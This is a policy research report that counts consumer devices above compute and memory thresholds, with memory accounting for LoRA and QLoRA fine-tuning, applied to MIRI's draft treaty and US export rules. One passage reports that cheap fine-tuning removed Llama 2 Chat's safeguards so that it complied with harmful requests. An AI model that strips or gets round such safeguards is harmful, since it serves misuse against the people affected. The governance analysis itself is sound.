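# Counting the consumer devices above successive compute and memory thresholds

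## What is counted and how a fleet is estimated

Most proposals to regulate artificial intelligence through hardware concern data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips. Ordinary products such as gaming graphics cards, desktop computers, game consoles and phones can do the same arithmetic, though they are mostly slower and have less memory. A rule based on speed and memory will therefore cover some of them if its thresholds are low enough. A government that wanted to cover every device able to train or fine-tune a certain model would need to know how many such devices there are, how many people and organizations own them, and at how many addresses they are kept.

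The method is to set a threshold, estimate how many devices in each class meet it, and then convert devices into owners and sites. The count is worldwide, as of 30 June 2026.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, used to compute an output, such as an answer, from an input, such as a question. Training sets the parameters by passing a large amount of data through the model and adjusting them slightly each time. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model further, for a special task or a different style of answering. Running a model, called inference, computes outputs without changing the parameters.

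Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from the start. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that it usually takes around 1% of the original computation. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. According to *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning typically costs under 10% as much as the original training, and often under 0.1%. Even inexpensive fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In an experiment described in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics processor to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters Meta had made public. The altered model complied with harmful requests in the vast majority of cases. A rule aimed at fine-tuning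 therefore has to cover much smaller hardware than a rule aimed at training.

Computing rate and memory limit this work in different ways. The rate sets how long a job takes. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and a training run has a size in FLOP; a device has a speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a rate of 312 TFLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A device with 10 TFLOP/s needs 31 weeks for the same job. (Both figures assume peak speed. Real training falls well short of it, and Sastry and colleagues reckon with 30% in one of their cost estimates.)

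Memory determines whether a job fits on a device. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a model with X billion parameters takes about 2X gigabytes in 16-bit form, or two bytes per parameter. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) adds 25% for working space. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs 20 GB. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 5 GB but may lower quality. Ordinary training takes several times more memory than running the model, because the device must also hold a correction for every parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. Owners without enough memory can split the model across several devices or move parts of it in and out of slower memory, but both methods take longer.

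A fast machine may have too little memory to load a model that another machine of about the same price can load. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) compares a £3,999 laptop with Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics chip and 24 GB of memory with Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small £4,200 desktop with 128 GB. The Spark can load a 70-billion-parameter model and the laptop cannot. The comparison mistakenly labels the model's listed size of about 40 GB as 16-bit. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, and the 40 GB figure fits 4-bit compression. Such errors are common enough that any statement of what a device "can run" needs to include the precision.

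Legal limits can also apply either to a training run, measured in FLOP, or to hardware, measured in FLOP/s and GB. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever machines were used. One A100 at peak speed would need about a thousand years to reach that total, and a thousand A100s would need one year. A hardware limit applies to a machine regardless of its use. Executive Order 14110, which the United States adopted in 2023 and has since revoked, used both kinds of limit. It required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) likewise allows for either unit in an international agreement. Converting a limit on a run into a limit on a device requires assumptions about how many devices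 work together and for how long.

### The device classes and the six Steps

The count covers five classes of device:

- Gaming graphics cards, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 with 12 GB of its own video memory.
- Unified-memory computers, in which the main and graphics processors share one pool of memory. Apple's Mac Studio is the usual example, and one version has 256 GB.
- Workstations, the desktops of engineers and film studios, often with a professional card such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB).
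- Game consoles, such as Sony's PlayStation 5, with 16 GB.
- Phones, such as the basic iPhone 17, with 8 GB.

Makers advertise speed in several incompatible ways, and many headline figures rely on sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. The count uses the dense FP16 rate, which is the peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic without that shortcut. It compares devices with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory and a rate of 989 TFLOP/s, defined as one H100-equivalent. "Memory" means accelerator memory, which the processor doing the AI work can use directly.

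| Step | Rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents | Largest model that fits, 16-bit (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a set of devices) | 15,824 | 1,280 | 16 | 512 |
| 2 | 989 | 80 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 300 | 24 | 0.30 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 16 | 0.10 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 8 | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 0.01 | 3.2 |

The last column concerns running a model. It applies the 25% allowance from *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* and generously assumes that all the memory is free. Only Step 1 applies to devices taken together, and enough consumer devices can reach it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so 49 such cards exceed the computing rate in Step 1. At 24 GB each, 54 cards exceed its memory threshold.

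Each Step has a rate figure and a memory figure. Under the both-rule, a device is covered only if it meets both; under the either-rule, one is enough. The choice of rule affects phones. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) puts phones at 5 to 7 TFLOP/s, below the Step 6 rate, while the phones in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) have between 8 and 16 GB, which meets the Step 6 memory figure. A phone with that rate and memory is covered under the either-rule but not the both-rule. Whether it meets the memory figure is also debatable, because the 2025 paper adds that a single phone app can typically use no more than 512 MB, regardless of the phone's advertised memory.

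### From yearly sales to a fleet

The fleet is the stock of devices in working order at a given date. No register of consumer devices exists, so the estimate starts from sales. For each class and each Step:

**devices above the Step = sum over sale years of (units sold × survival rate × share above the Step)**

The survival rate is the share of a year's devices that still work at the reference date. The share above the Step is a share of units, because counting models would mislead. If one model in ten passes and it is the expensive one, it may account for 2% of sales.

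An invented class of graphics card shows the working. Makers sell 10 million a year, and each year more of them pass the Step.

| Sale year | Units sold (million) | Survival rate | Share above the Step | Still working and above (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 | 70% | 10% | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 10 | 90% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 10 | 100% | 40% | 4.0 |
| Total | 40 | | | 9.0 |

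Of 40 million cards, 34 million still work, and 9 million of those pass the Step. If the cards wore out twice as fast, with survival rates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the working fleet would shrink by 18%, to 28 million. The number above the Step would fall by only 11%, to 8 million, because most of the cards that pass are new. Errors in survival rates therefore matter less at a high Step than at a low one, where old devices also pass.

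Survival is the input with the weakest evidence. The closest published use of this method is AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which multiplies yearly spending on graphics processors by the computing performance each dollar bought and by the share still working. It found little data on how long the processors last and describes its lifespan estimates as highly speculative. Its central case assumes a mean of 6 years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, based partly on anecdotal reports. Its low case assumes a mean of 3 years, based on data-centre processors, and its high case assumes that every processor bought since 2010 still works. A card sold four years before the reference date has a 91% chance of still working in the central case and a 25% chance in the low case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes 3 to 6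 years for data-centre chips. A gaming card used for a few hours in the evening probably lasts longer than a chip that runs day and night. Some owners may put away cards that still work, but those cards still count as part of the fleet.

Every estimate in the count has a low, a central and a high value, with a note of which parts are measured and which are assumed. Unit sales figures usually come from company reports or market research, while survival rates are based mostly on judgement.

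### Checking sales against surveys

The second method uses a survey instead of sales figures. It multiplies the share of surveyed users whose device passes the Step by the total number of users. If 8% of 100 million gaming computers pass, the estimate is 8 million, close to the 9 million in the invented example.

The main survey of this kind covers users of Steam, Valve's game shop, and reports graphics memory by size. TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026) reports that 6.19% of Steam gamers had 24 GB or more in April 2026. These shares can change sharply within a month. ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the 24 GB share fell by 3.08 percentage points to 2.32% and the 16 GB share fell by 9.28 points to 17.07%, while the 8 GB share rose by 8.09 points to 35.01%. ITHome attributes the changes to the spread of new mainstream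 cards. That is hard to believe, because more than half of the 24 GB group would have had to change cards or leave within a month, and the share of the most common single card, the RTX 5070, moved by only 0.12 points in the same survey. For every 100 million users, the one-month fall in the 24 GB share amounts to about 3 million devices at the memory level of Step 3.

Faulty readings are a likelier cause, though nobody has established this. PC Gamer (2026) reported early in the year that Valve had fixed an error in how the survey read some cards' memory. When 16 GB ranked first in August, HotHardware suspected another measurement quirk, since older and cheaper cards dominate on Steam. The survey is voluntary, and its sample also shifts. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) links a jump in one hardware category in September, and its reversal in October, to an influx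 of Chinese users who then dropped out of the sample. Averaging over months helps with a shifting sample. To avoid misread memory, it is safer to start from the named card models, whose memory is known, than from the survey's memory table.

Comparing the two methods is useful because their errors have different causes. Sales figures include cards that have failed and cards in offices and laboratories, while a Steam survey leaves out nearly everyone who does not play. If sales pointed to 9 million devices and the survey to 5 million, either the assumed survival rates would be too high or about 4 million cards would be working outside gaming, and both explanations can be checked. A comparison can also rule out an estimate. AI Impacts (2016) tested an earlier figure for the world's computing capacity, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s, against hardware prices and found that it implied yearly spending of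 13% to 1,300% of gross world product.

### What others have counted

Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips (those made on processes of 7 nanometres or finer) produced in 2022. They argue from this that rules for AI chips can leave almost all other computing alone. The estimate covers only one year's production, counts a phone processor the same as an H100, and doesn't show how many of the other chips would pass a lower threshold. The AI share is much larger when measured in silicon wafers, since a large AI chip uses far more of a wafer than a phone chip does. By that measure, Epoch AI finds that the four biggest designers of AI chips took about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025.

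World totals of computing power help little because they do not show how that power is distributed across devices. Azhar and colleagues multiply the number of PCs, mobile devices and servers by an average rate for each class. A class that averages 20 TFLOP/s may consist of identical devices, none of which passes Step 5, or of many weak devices and a few that pass Step 3. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* deliberately excludes consumer devices because pooling them would be too difficult in practice.

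Shares of devices by memory size were published before Steam's recent figures. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (2010) used data from computers that volunteers lend to scientific projects. It reports that fewer than 2% of the machines with a graphics processor had more than 1 GB of graphics memory. Such shares cover only memory, and they must be multiplied by a total number of devices to give a count.

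Data-centre chips are much better documented than consumer devices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of them traced to the company that owns them. They exclude consumer graphics processors and leave to further research whether those chips could also be used to break an agreement. Nobody appears to have published a count of consumer devices above a stated computing rate and memory.

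## Turning a training limit into a device threshold

To turn a training limit, counted in FLOP, into a threshold for device speed, a regulator has to decide how long a training run could plausibly last and how close to peak speed the hardware would operate. The length of the run matters because a device that would need 60 years to complete a forbidden run is no practical concern, while one that would need a week clearly is.

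### Operations, speed and time

The number of operations a device completes is its rate multiplied by its running time, less whatever it loses while its arithmetic units wait for data. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the device reaches on average. This gives

**time = FLOP ÷ (rate × utilization)**

or, if the regulator fixes the time first, rate = FLOP ÷ (time × utilization).

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training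 of models that predate the treaty. Developers have already released many large models for anyone to download. The treaty cannot stop people from using these models, but the lower limit is meant to prevent large modifications to them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. The formula gives nearly the same times. An H100's 8-bit rate is about 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice its 16-bit rate, so 16 of them at 50% utilization perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 takes 731 days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for the larger run.

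Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit arithmetic and the 30% utilization that Sastry and colleagues used, the same 16 chips take more than three times as long, or 24 days for the smaller run and 6.7 years for the larger one.

The training limit also depends on how operations are counted, since an 8-bit multiplication is less work than a 16-bit one. The draft uses either the number of operations in the format actually used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Each 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation. The hardware limit, however, uses the 16-bit rate, so a chip that is especially fast at low precision reaches the training limit sooner than its 16-bit rate suggests. At 50% utilization, hardware with the 16-bit rate of 16 H100s needs 14.6 days for 10^22 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 7.3 days in 8-bit.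 If the chips doubled their speed again in 4-bit arithmetic, and training still worked at that precision, the same run would take 3.7 days.

The formula can also convert a training limit into a device threshold. To complete 10^22 FLOP within a year at 30% utilization, a single device needs about 1,060 TFLOP/s, slightly more than one H100 provides. Step 2 is close to that threshold.

### The 16-chip limit

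The draft's hardware limit applies to any "covered chip cluster", which it defines as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s (Step 1). Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, the connections between their housings carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or they work together over a network. Every such cluster would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

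Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a set that size can reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would take impractically long to reach the ban threshold. Few individuals own that much hardware, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A lower figure would also be harder to enforce, though they accept that it might have to fall to 8. Sixteen is already low compared with other proposals; *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers only rules on thousands of AI chips used for several months.

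The draft does not exempt consumer hardware. Its definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors, the neural processors in phones and laptops, and possibly hardware designed for other purposes that owners can adapt. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other chips. Their working test is whether a set of chips could train or run AI models and whether the set exceeds the limit.

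The first version of the definition mentioned only computing capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced the memory limit of 1,280 GB. The change is meant to counter cheaters who spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the computing limit, and train one model over the internet. The treaty already prohibited this, but the owner of a discovered site could have denied any connection with the others. Using a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments, MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. MIRI published these estimates before the full research report, so they are best treated as provisional.

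### Memory for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model

Limits of this size restrict very little fine-tuning. For a rule meant to do so, memory matters more than speed. The amount of memory needed depends on the fine-tuning method, as the example of a model with 8 billion parameters shows.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the usual accounting for Adam, the most common procedure for updating parameters, when most of the arithmetic runs in 16 bits. Each parameter needs:

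- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction that the current batch of data calls for
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each

The total is 16 bytes, so 8 billion parameters take 128 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same figure.

Activations, the intermediate results that the device keeps until it has computed the gradients, need additional memory. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues give 24 GB for the 16 bytes per parameter and another 60 GB for activations when the model processes 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each at once. Discarding most activations and recomputing them later reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third.

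Other published totals are lower. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites about 60 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 8.6 bytes per parameter. At these ratios, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 96 GB or 69 GB. The differences probably come from the precision of the stored averages and from what each total includes. Step 2 has 80 GB, so the model fits only by the lowest of the three estimates. *BananaVLM* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needs more than 80 GB even with memory-saving measures, which supports the higher figures.

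**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. A layer of the model is a large table of numbers, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. Training adjusts only B and A, so the device needs gradients and running averages only for those two tables. *BananaVLM* gives a typical example in which W is 4,096 by 4,096 and has 16.8 million numbers, while B and A, with an inner width of 64, have 524,000 in total, 32 times fewer.

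The remaining memory mainly holds the frozen model, at 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB for 8 billion parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, reports cutting the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. That is exactly 2 bytes per parameter, so the rest had become small by comparison. The overhead is a larger share on a small model. The LoRA survey reports about 23 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, just within the 24 GB of an RTX 4090 gaming card. In the same proportion, 8 billion parameters need about 26 GB. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports 30.9 GB for Meta's Llama 3 8B. It gives the same figure for batches of four and eight texts, which is odd because a larger batch should need more memory. By either estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model needs slightly more memory than the figure in Step 3.

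**QLoRA**, by Dettmers and colleagues, also compresses the frozen model to 4 bits per parameter, or 4 GB in this example. In their breakdown for a 7-billion-parameter model, training itself added little memory. The compressed model took 5,048 MB, more than the 3,500 MB expected at 4 bits per parameter. The added tables took 26 MB, and the gradients passing through them took 567 MB, or 18 MB per text with recomputation. When memory use briefly peaks, QLoRA moves some of the running averages to the computer's main memory.

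For Llama 3 8B in 4-bit form, *FinLoRA* reports 8.26 GB with four texts per batch and 8.65 GB with eight. Extrapolating linearly gives just under 8 GB for one text at a time. The job would therefore barely fit in the 8 GB available at Steps 5 and 6, and might not fit if the computer's display uses the same memory. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) also puts LoRA with compression below 8 GB. Shorter texts or a slightly smaller model would free some memory.

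| Method | Memory by calculation, 8 billion parameters | Published totals | Least demanding Step with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB plus activations | 60 GB to over 80 GB for 7 billion | None (Step 2 by the lowest account) |
| LoRA, 16-bit model | 16 GB plus overhead | 30.9 GB for 8 billion | Step 2 |
| LoRA, 8-bit model | 8 GB plus overhead | 11.4 GB for 8 billion | Step 4 |
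| QLoRA, 4-bit model | 4 GB plus overhead | 8.3 GB for 8 billion | Step 4 (Steps 5 and 6 borderline) |

Every row uses the same model and training data. A regulator who had based the memory threshold on full fine-tuning would have set it above an H100's memory, but the same job now fits on a mid-range gaming card. Memory requirements have also fallen for larger models. With QLoRA, a 24 GB card can fine-tune a model with 33 billion parameters, and a 48 GB card can fine-tune one with 65 billion.

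There is only weak evidence that the lower-memory methods give worse results, which would mean that the higher threshold still protects against the most capable modified models. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four families of model, including GPT-3. Dettmers and colleagues could not reproduce this on a 7-billion-parameter model with the usual settings, which add the narrow tables to only some parts of each layer. Once they added them to all the linear layers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, and compression to 4 bits caused no measurable loss in performance. Their tests covered instruction-following and standard language tasks. Teaching a model a large body of new material may be harder with so few adjustable numbers. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) still uses the method to fit a model with several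 billion parameters on one ordinary graphics processor.

Owners of several devices that each fall below the threshold can also do full fine-tuning. Rajbhandari and colleagues divide all 16 bytes per parameter among the participating processors. Six 24 GB cards can hold 128 GB at about 21 GB each, which leaves a little memory for activations. This method requires about 50% more communication between cards than standard data-parallel training, and gaming cards usually have slower connections than data-centre chips.

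### Time for 10 million tokens

The usual estimate for the computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing one token takes 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find the gradients takes about 4 more. LoRA skips much of the backward work because most parameters stay fixed. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens a second per chip on GPT-3 with LoRA, compared with 32.5 for full fine-tuning. On a device with little memory, recomputing activations adds about 2 operations per parameter, so 6 remains a fair figure for LoRA.

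Ten million tokens are about 7.5 million English words, which is ample for changing a model's behaviour. Dettmers and colleagues got better chatbots from a set of 9,000 examples than from one of 450,000. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, about 20,000 times below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The same model would have to train on 208 billion tokens to reach that threshold.

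The next table applies the time formula to both jobs, with the rate in each Step and a utilization of 30%. It ignores memory.

| Step | Rate (TFLOP/s) | 10 million tokens, 8 billion parameters | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,824 | 1.7 minutes | 24 days |
| 2 | 989 | 27 minutes | 1.1 years |
| 3 | 300 | 1.5 hours | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 100 | 4.4 hours | 11 years |
| 5 | 30 | 15 hours | 35 years |
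| 6 | 10 | 44 hours | 106 years |

Speed separates the Steps well for the large run but barely does for fine-tuning, because even the slowest device can finish that job over a weekend. To cover every device able to fine-tune the model within a day, a regulator would have to set the threshold at 18.5 TFLOP/s, between Steps 5 and 6. Allowing a week would lower it to 2.6 TFLOP/s, which is slower than a modern phone. A speed limit can therefore keep a single consumer device from training a large model from scratch, but not from fine-tuning a small one if its owner is willing to wait. Only a memory limit could prevent that, and the choice of fine-tuning method has reduced the memory needed to 8 GB.

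A threshold also ages, since the computation needed for a given capability falls each year.

### Which rate counts

Manufacturers can publish rates for a single product that differ by a factor of 16. Nvidia advertises its RTX 5090 gaming card, which has 32 GB of memory, at 3,352 trillion operations a second. By that figure, the card would be more than three times as fast as an H100.

| RTX 5090 rating | Trillion operations per second | Highest rate threshold passed |
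|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity (advertised) | 3,352 | Step 2 |
| 4-bit, dense | 1,676 | Step 2 |
| 8-bit, dense | 838 | Step 3 |
| 16-bit, dense, 16-bit accumulation | 419 | Step 3 |
| 16-bit, dense, 32-bit accumulation | 210 | Step 4 |

Sparsity accounts for the first factor of two. The hardware can skip half the multiplications if half the model's numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not produce that pattern, and both the MIRI draft and the US export rules use ratings that exclude sparsity.

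The relevant rating for QLoRA is the card's 16-bit rate. Dettmers and colleagues store the model in 4 bits but convert each compressed table back to 16 bits before multiplying, so compression saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic. The ratings of neural processors in phones and laptops usually refer to 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, so they also need to be converted to 16-bit rates.

The least familiar of these choices is the precision of accumulation. Multiplying two tables of numbers means adding up long series of products, and the chip can keep the running sum in 16 or 32 bits. Training normally uses 32 bits because rounding errors build up in a 16-bit sum. Many of Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed with 32-bit sums, while an H100 keeps its full 989 TFLOP/s. An RTX 5090's peak rate is 0.42 of an H100's, but its rate for typical training is only 0.21 of an H100's, which drops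 it below the rate figure in Step 3.

For gaming cards, the count uses the dense FP16 rate with 16-bit accumulation. Regulators can read that figure from a specification, and it matches the maximum-rate convention in export law. But it overstates how well gaming cards train models relative to data-centre chips, so anyone making that comparison should halve it. The earlier estimate that 49 high-end gaming cards exceed the computing rate in Step 1 also uses this peak rate. With 32-bit accumulation, it would take 97 cards.

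### Conversion to the export-control unit

US export controls on AI chips state performance in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP, which combines speed and precision:

**TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions, without sparsity) × bit length**

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula includes a factor of 2. For a device with a known FP16 rate, TPP is that rate in TFLOP/s multiplied by 16. Step 3 converts to 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is also the main performance threshold in the US export controls. Step 4 converts to 1,600, Step 5 to 480 and Step 6 to 160.

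The TPP of one H100 is easy to confuse with the combined rate of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s, because both are 989 × 16 = 15,824. The 16 is the number of bits in the TPP calculation and the number of chips in the combined rate. The TPP of all 16 chips together is 253,184.

TPP removes most of the confusion over precision because its formula includes bit length. The RTX 5090 scores 6,704 whether the calculation uses 1,676 in 4-bit arithmetic, 838 in 8-bit or 419 in 16-bit. On the accumulation question, the rule requires the maximum rate that is theoretically possible. This puts the RTX 5090 above 4,800, although it would score about 3,350 at its usual training rate.

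The US export rules also covered some products that the Commerce Department probably had not meant to control. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that several general-purpose processors had crossed the thresholds, including 13 Intel Xeon server processors that might need an expedited licence for export to China. Makers had been adding circuits for AI arithmetic to such processors. The rules also did not specify whether to calculate performance from the guaranteed base clock speed or the higher boost speed. Gaming cards have both speeds too, so a device threshold would need to specify one.

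Makers also design products to fit a threshold. CSET lists the GeForce RTX 4090D among the chips that Nvidia made for China by disabling parts of existing designs. The ordinary RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so a modest cut was enough to bring it below 4,800. Wherever a regulator sets a threshold, some later products will probably fall just below it and be nearly as useful as those just above it.

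### Both figures or either one

Counting only devices that exceed both the compute and memory thresholds makes sense because a training job needs both. But makers can avoid this rule by staying below just one threshold. For example, they could sell a very fast card that falls just below the memory threshold, and owners could split a model across several of them. Counting devices that exceed either threshold would miss fewer useful devices but include many harmless ones.

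The US government used a two-figure test in January 2026, when it eased its policy on chip exports to China and Macau. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), a chip can move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit stays under the presumption of denial. The memory figure measures how fast data moves in and out, not capacity. A machine with a lot of slow memory would easily exceed 80 GB but stay far below 6,500 GB/s.

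The two rules differ most for machines with a lot of memory but relatively little compute. Apple has sold the Mac Studio with 512 GB of unified memory. At an assumed 30 TFLOP/s, a desktop computer with that much memory passes Step 2 under the either-rule because of its memory, and an H100 passes the same step. Under the both-rule, the desktop passes only Step 5. The RTX 5090, with 32 GB and 419 TFLOP/s, passes Step 3 under both rules.

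The MIRI draft applies the either-rule to sets of devices, so a cluster is covered if either its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds the limit. Three of these desktops in one room have 1,536 GB of memory, above the 1,280 GB limit, but only 90 TFLOP/s, or 0.6% of the compute limit. Even at 100 TFLOP/s each, they would reach only 1.9%. They count as a cluster because they are in the same place, even if they aren't networked. A small film studio could therefore own a covered chip cluster without having bought anything its owner considers AI hardware.

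The three desktops pose little risk of the kind the draft addresses. At 30% utilization they would need about 12 years to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and about 1,200 years to reach the banned level. MIRI added the memory limit to catch hidden groups of data-centre chips, which combine large memory with high speed. Scher and colleagues want ordinary people to stay well below the limit and remark that a few old game consoles would not cross it, but the three desktops do cross it if their memory counts.

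It is unclear whether unified memory counts. The definition uses the term "accelerator memory" without explaining it, and in unified-memory computers the graphics processor can use most of the shared pool directly. MIRI's April post describes the same limit as one on high-bandwidth memory, a stacked type that is common in data-centre chips but absent from these desktops and from gaming cards. If the treaty adopted that narrower term, neither the desktops' memory nor the gaming cards' would count. A group of 54 gaming cards with 24 GB each would then no longer reach the memory threshold, and only their computing rate would matter.

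Requiring a set to reach both the compute and memory thresholds would exclude the three desktops without a new definition of memory. It would also weaken the amendment, because a hidden site could then hold any amount of memory as long as its computing rate stayed below 16 H100-equivalents. A narrower fix would be to apply the memory limit only to sets above a minimum computing rate. If that minimum were 1,000 TFLOP/s, for instance, the desktops would be exempt, but a site with two or more H100-class chips would still have to stay below 1,280 GB.

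## Counting gaming graphics cards

No gaming card meets either figure in Step 2, and only two models, Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, meet both figures in Step 3. Roughly 3 million of these cards were probably working on 30 June 2026. The count rises to about 25 million cards and laptop chips at Step 4 and 140 million at Step 5. These totals are rough because estimates based on shipments are more than twice as high as those based on Steam's survey.

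Industry totals often combine discrete and integrated graphics processors. A discrete processor is a separate chip with its own memory, on a card in a desktop or on the main board of a laptop. An integrated one is part of the main processor and shares the computer's main memory. TechSpot's *Discrete GPU shipments surged 12.2%* (2026) cites the market research firm Jon Peddie Research's total of 75.5 million PC graphics processors of both kinds for the second quarter of 2026. The same firm counted 12.5 million graphics cards in that quarter, or 17% of the total. Some of the other 63 million were discrete laptop chips, but most were integrated processors, which the count of gaming cards excludes.

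### Card models and the Steps

Nvidia's advertised rates are eight times the dense FP16 rate for RTX 50 cards and four times for RTX 40 cards, so the rates below are the advertised ones divided by eight or four. The rates for older Nvidia cards and AMD's Radeon cards come from the makers' specifications. The last column gives each model's share of the computers in Steam's August 2026 survey.

| Model | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Highest Step, both-rule | Highest Step, either-rule | Steam share |
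|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 419 | 32 | 3 | 3 | 0.41% |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 0.69% |
| RTX 5080 | 225 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.62% |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 195 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.37% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 176 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.73% |
| RTX 3090 | 142 | 24 | 4 | 3 | 0.36% |
| Radeon RX 7900 XTX | 123 | 24 | 4 | 3 | 0.45% |
| RTX 5070 | 124 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3.56% |
| RTX 4070 | 117 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 1.70% |
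| RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB version) | 95 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 2.41% with the 8 GB version |
| RTX 5060 | 77 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2.98% |
| RTX 4060 | 61 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3.42% |
| RTX 4060 (laptop) | 58 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3.63% |
| RTX 3060 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 3.76% |
| RTX 2060 | 52 | 6 | none | 5 | 1.59% |
| Radeon RX 6600 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.78% |
| GTX 1660 Super | 10 | 6 | none | 6 | 1.40% |
| GTX 1080 | 0.1 | 8 | none | 5 | 0.38% |

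The choice of rule matters most at Step 4. The RTX 5070 is fast enough but has 4 GB too little memory, while the larger-memory RTX 5060 Ti is 5 TFLOP/s too slow. At Step 3, the result depends on the accumulation convention, because no gaming card would meet the speed threshold at the halved rate usual in training.

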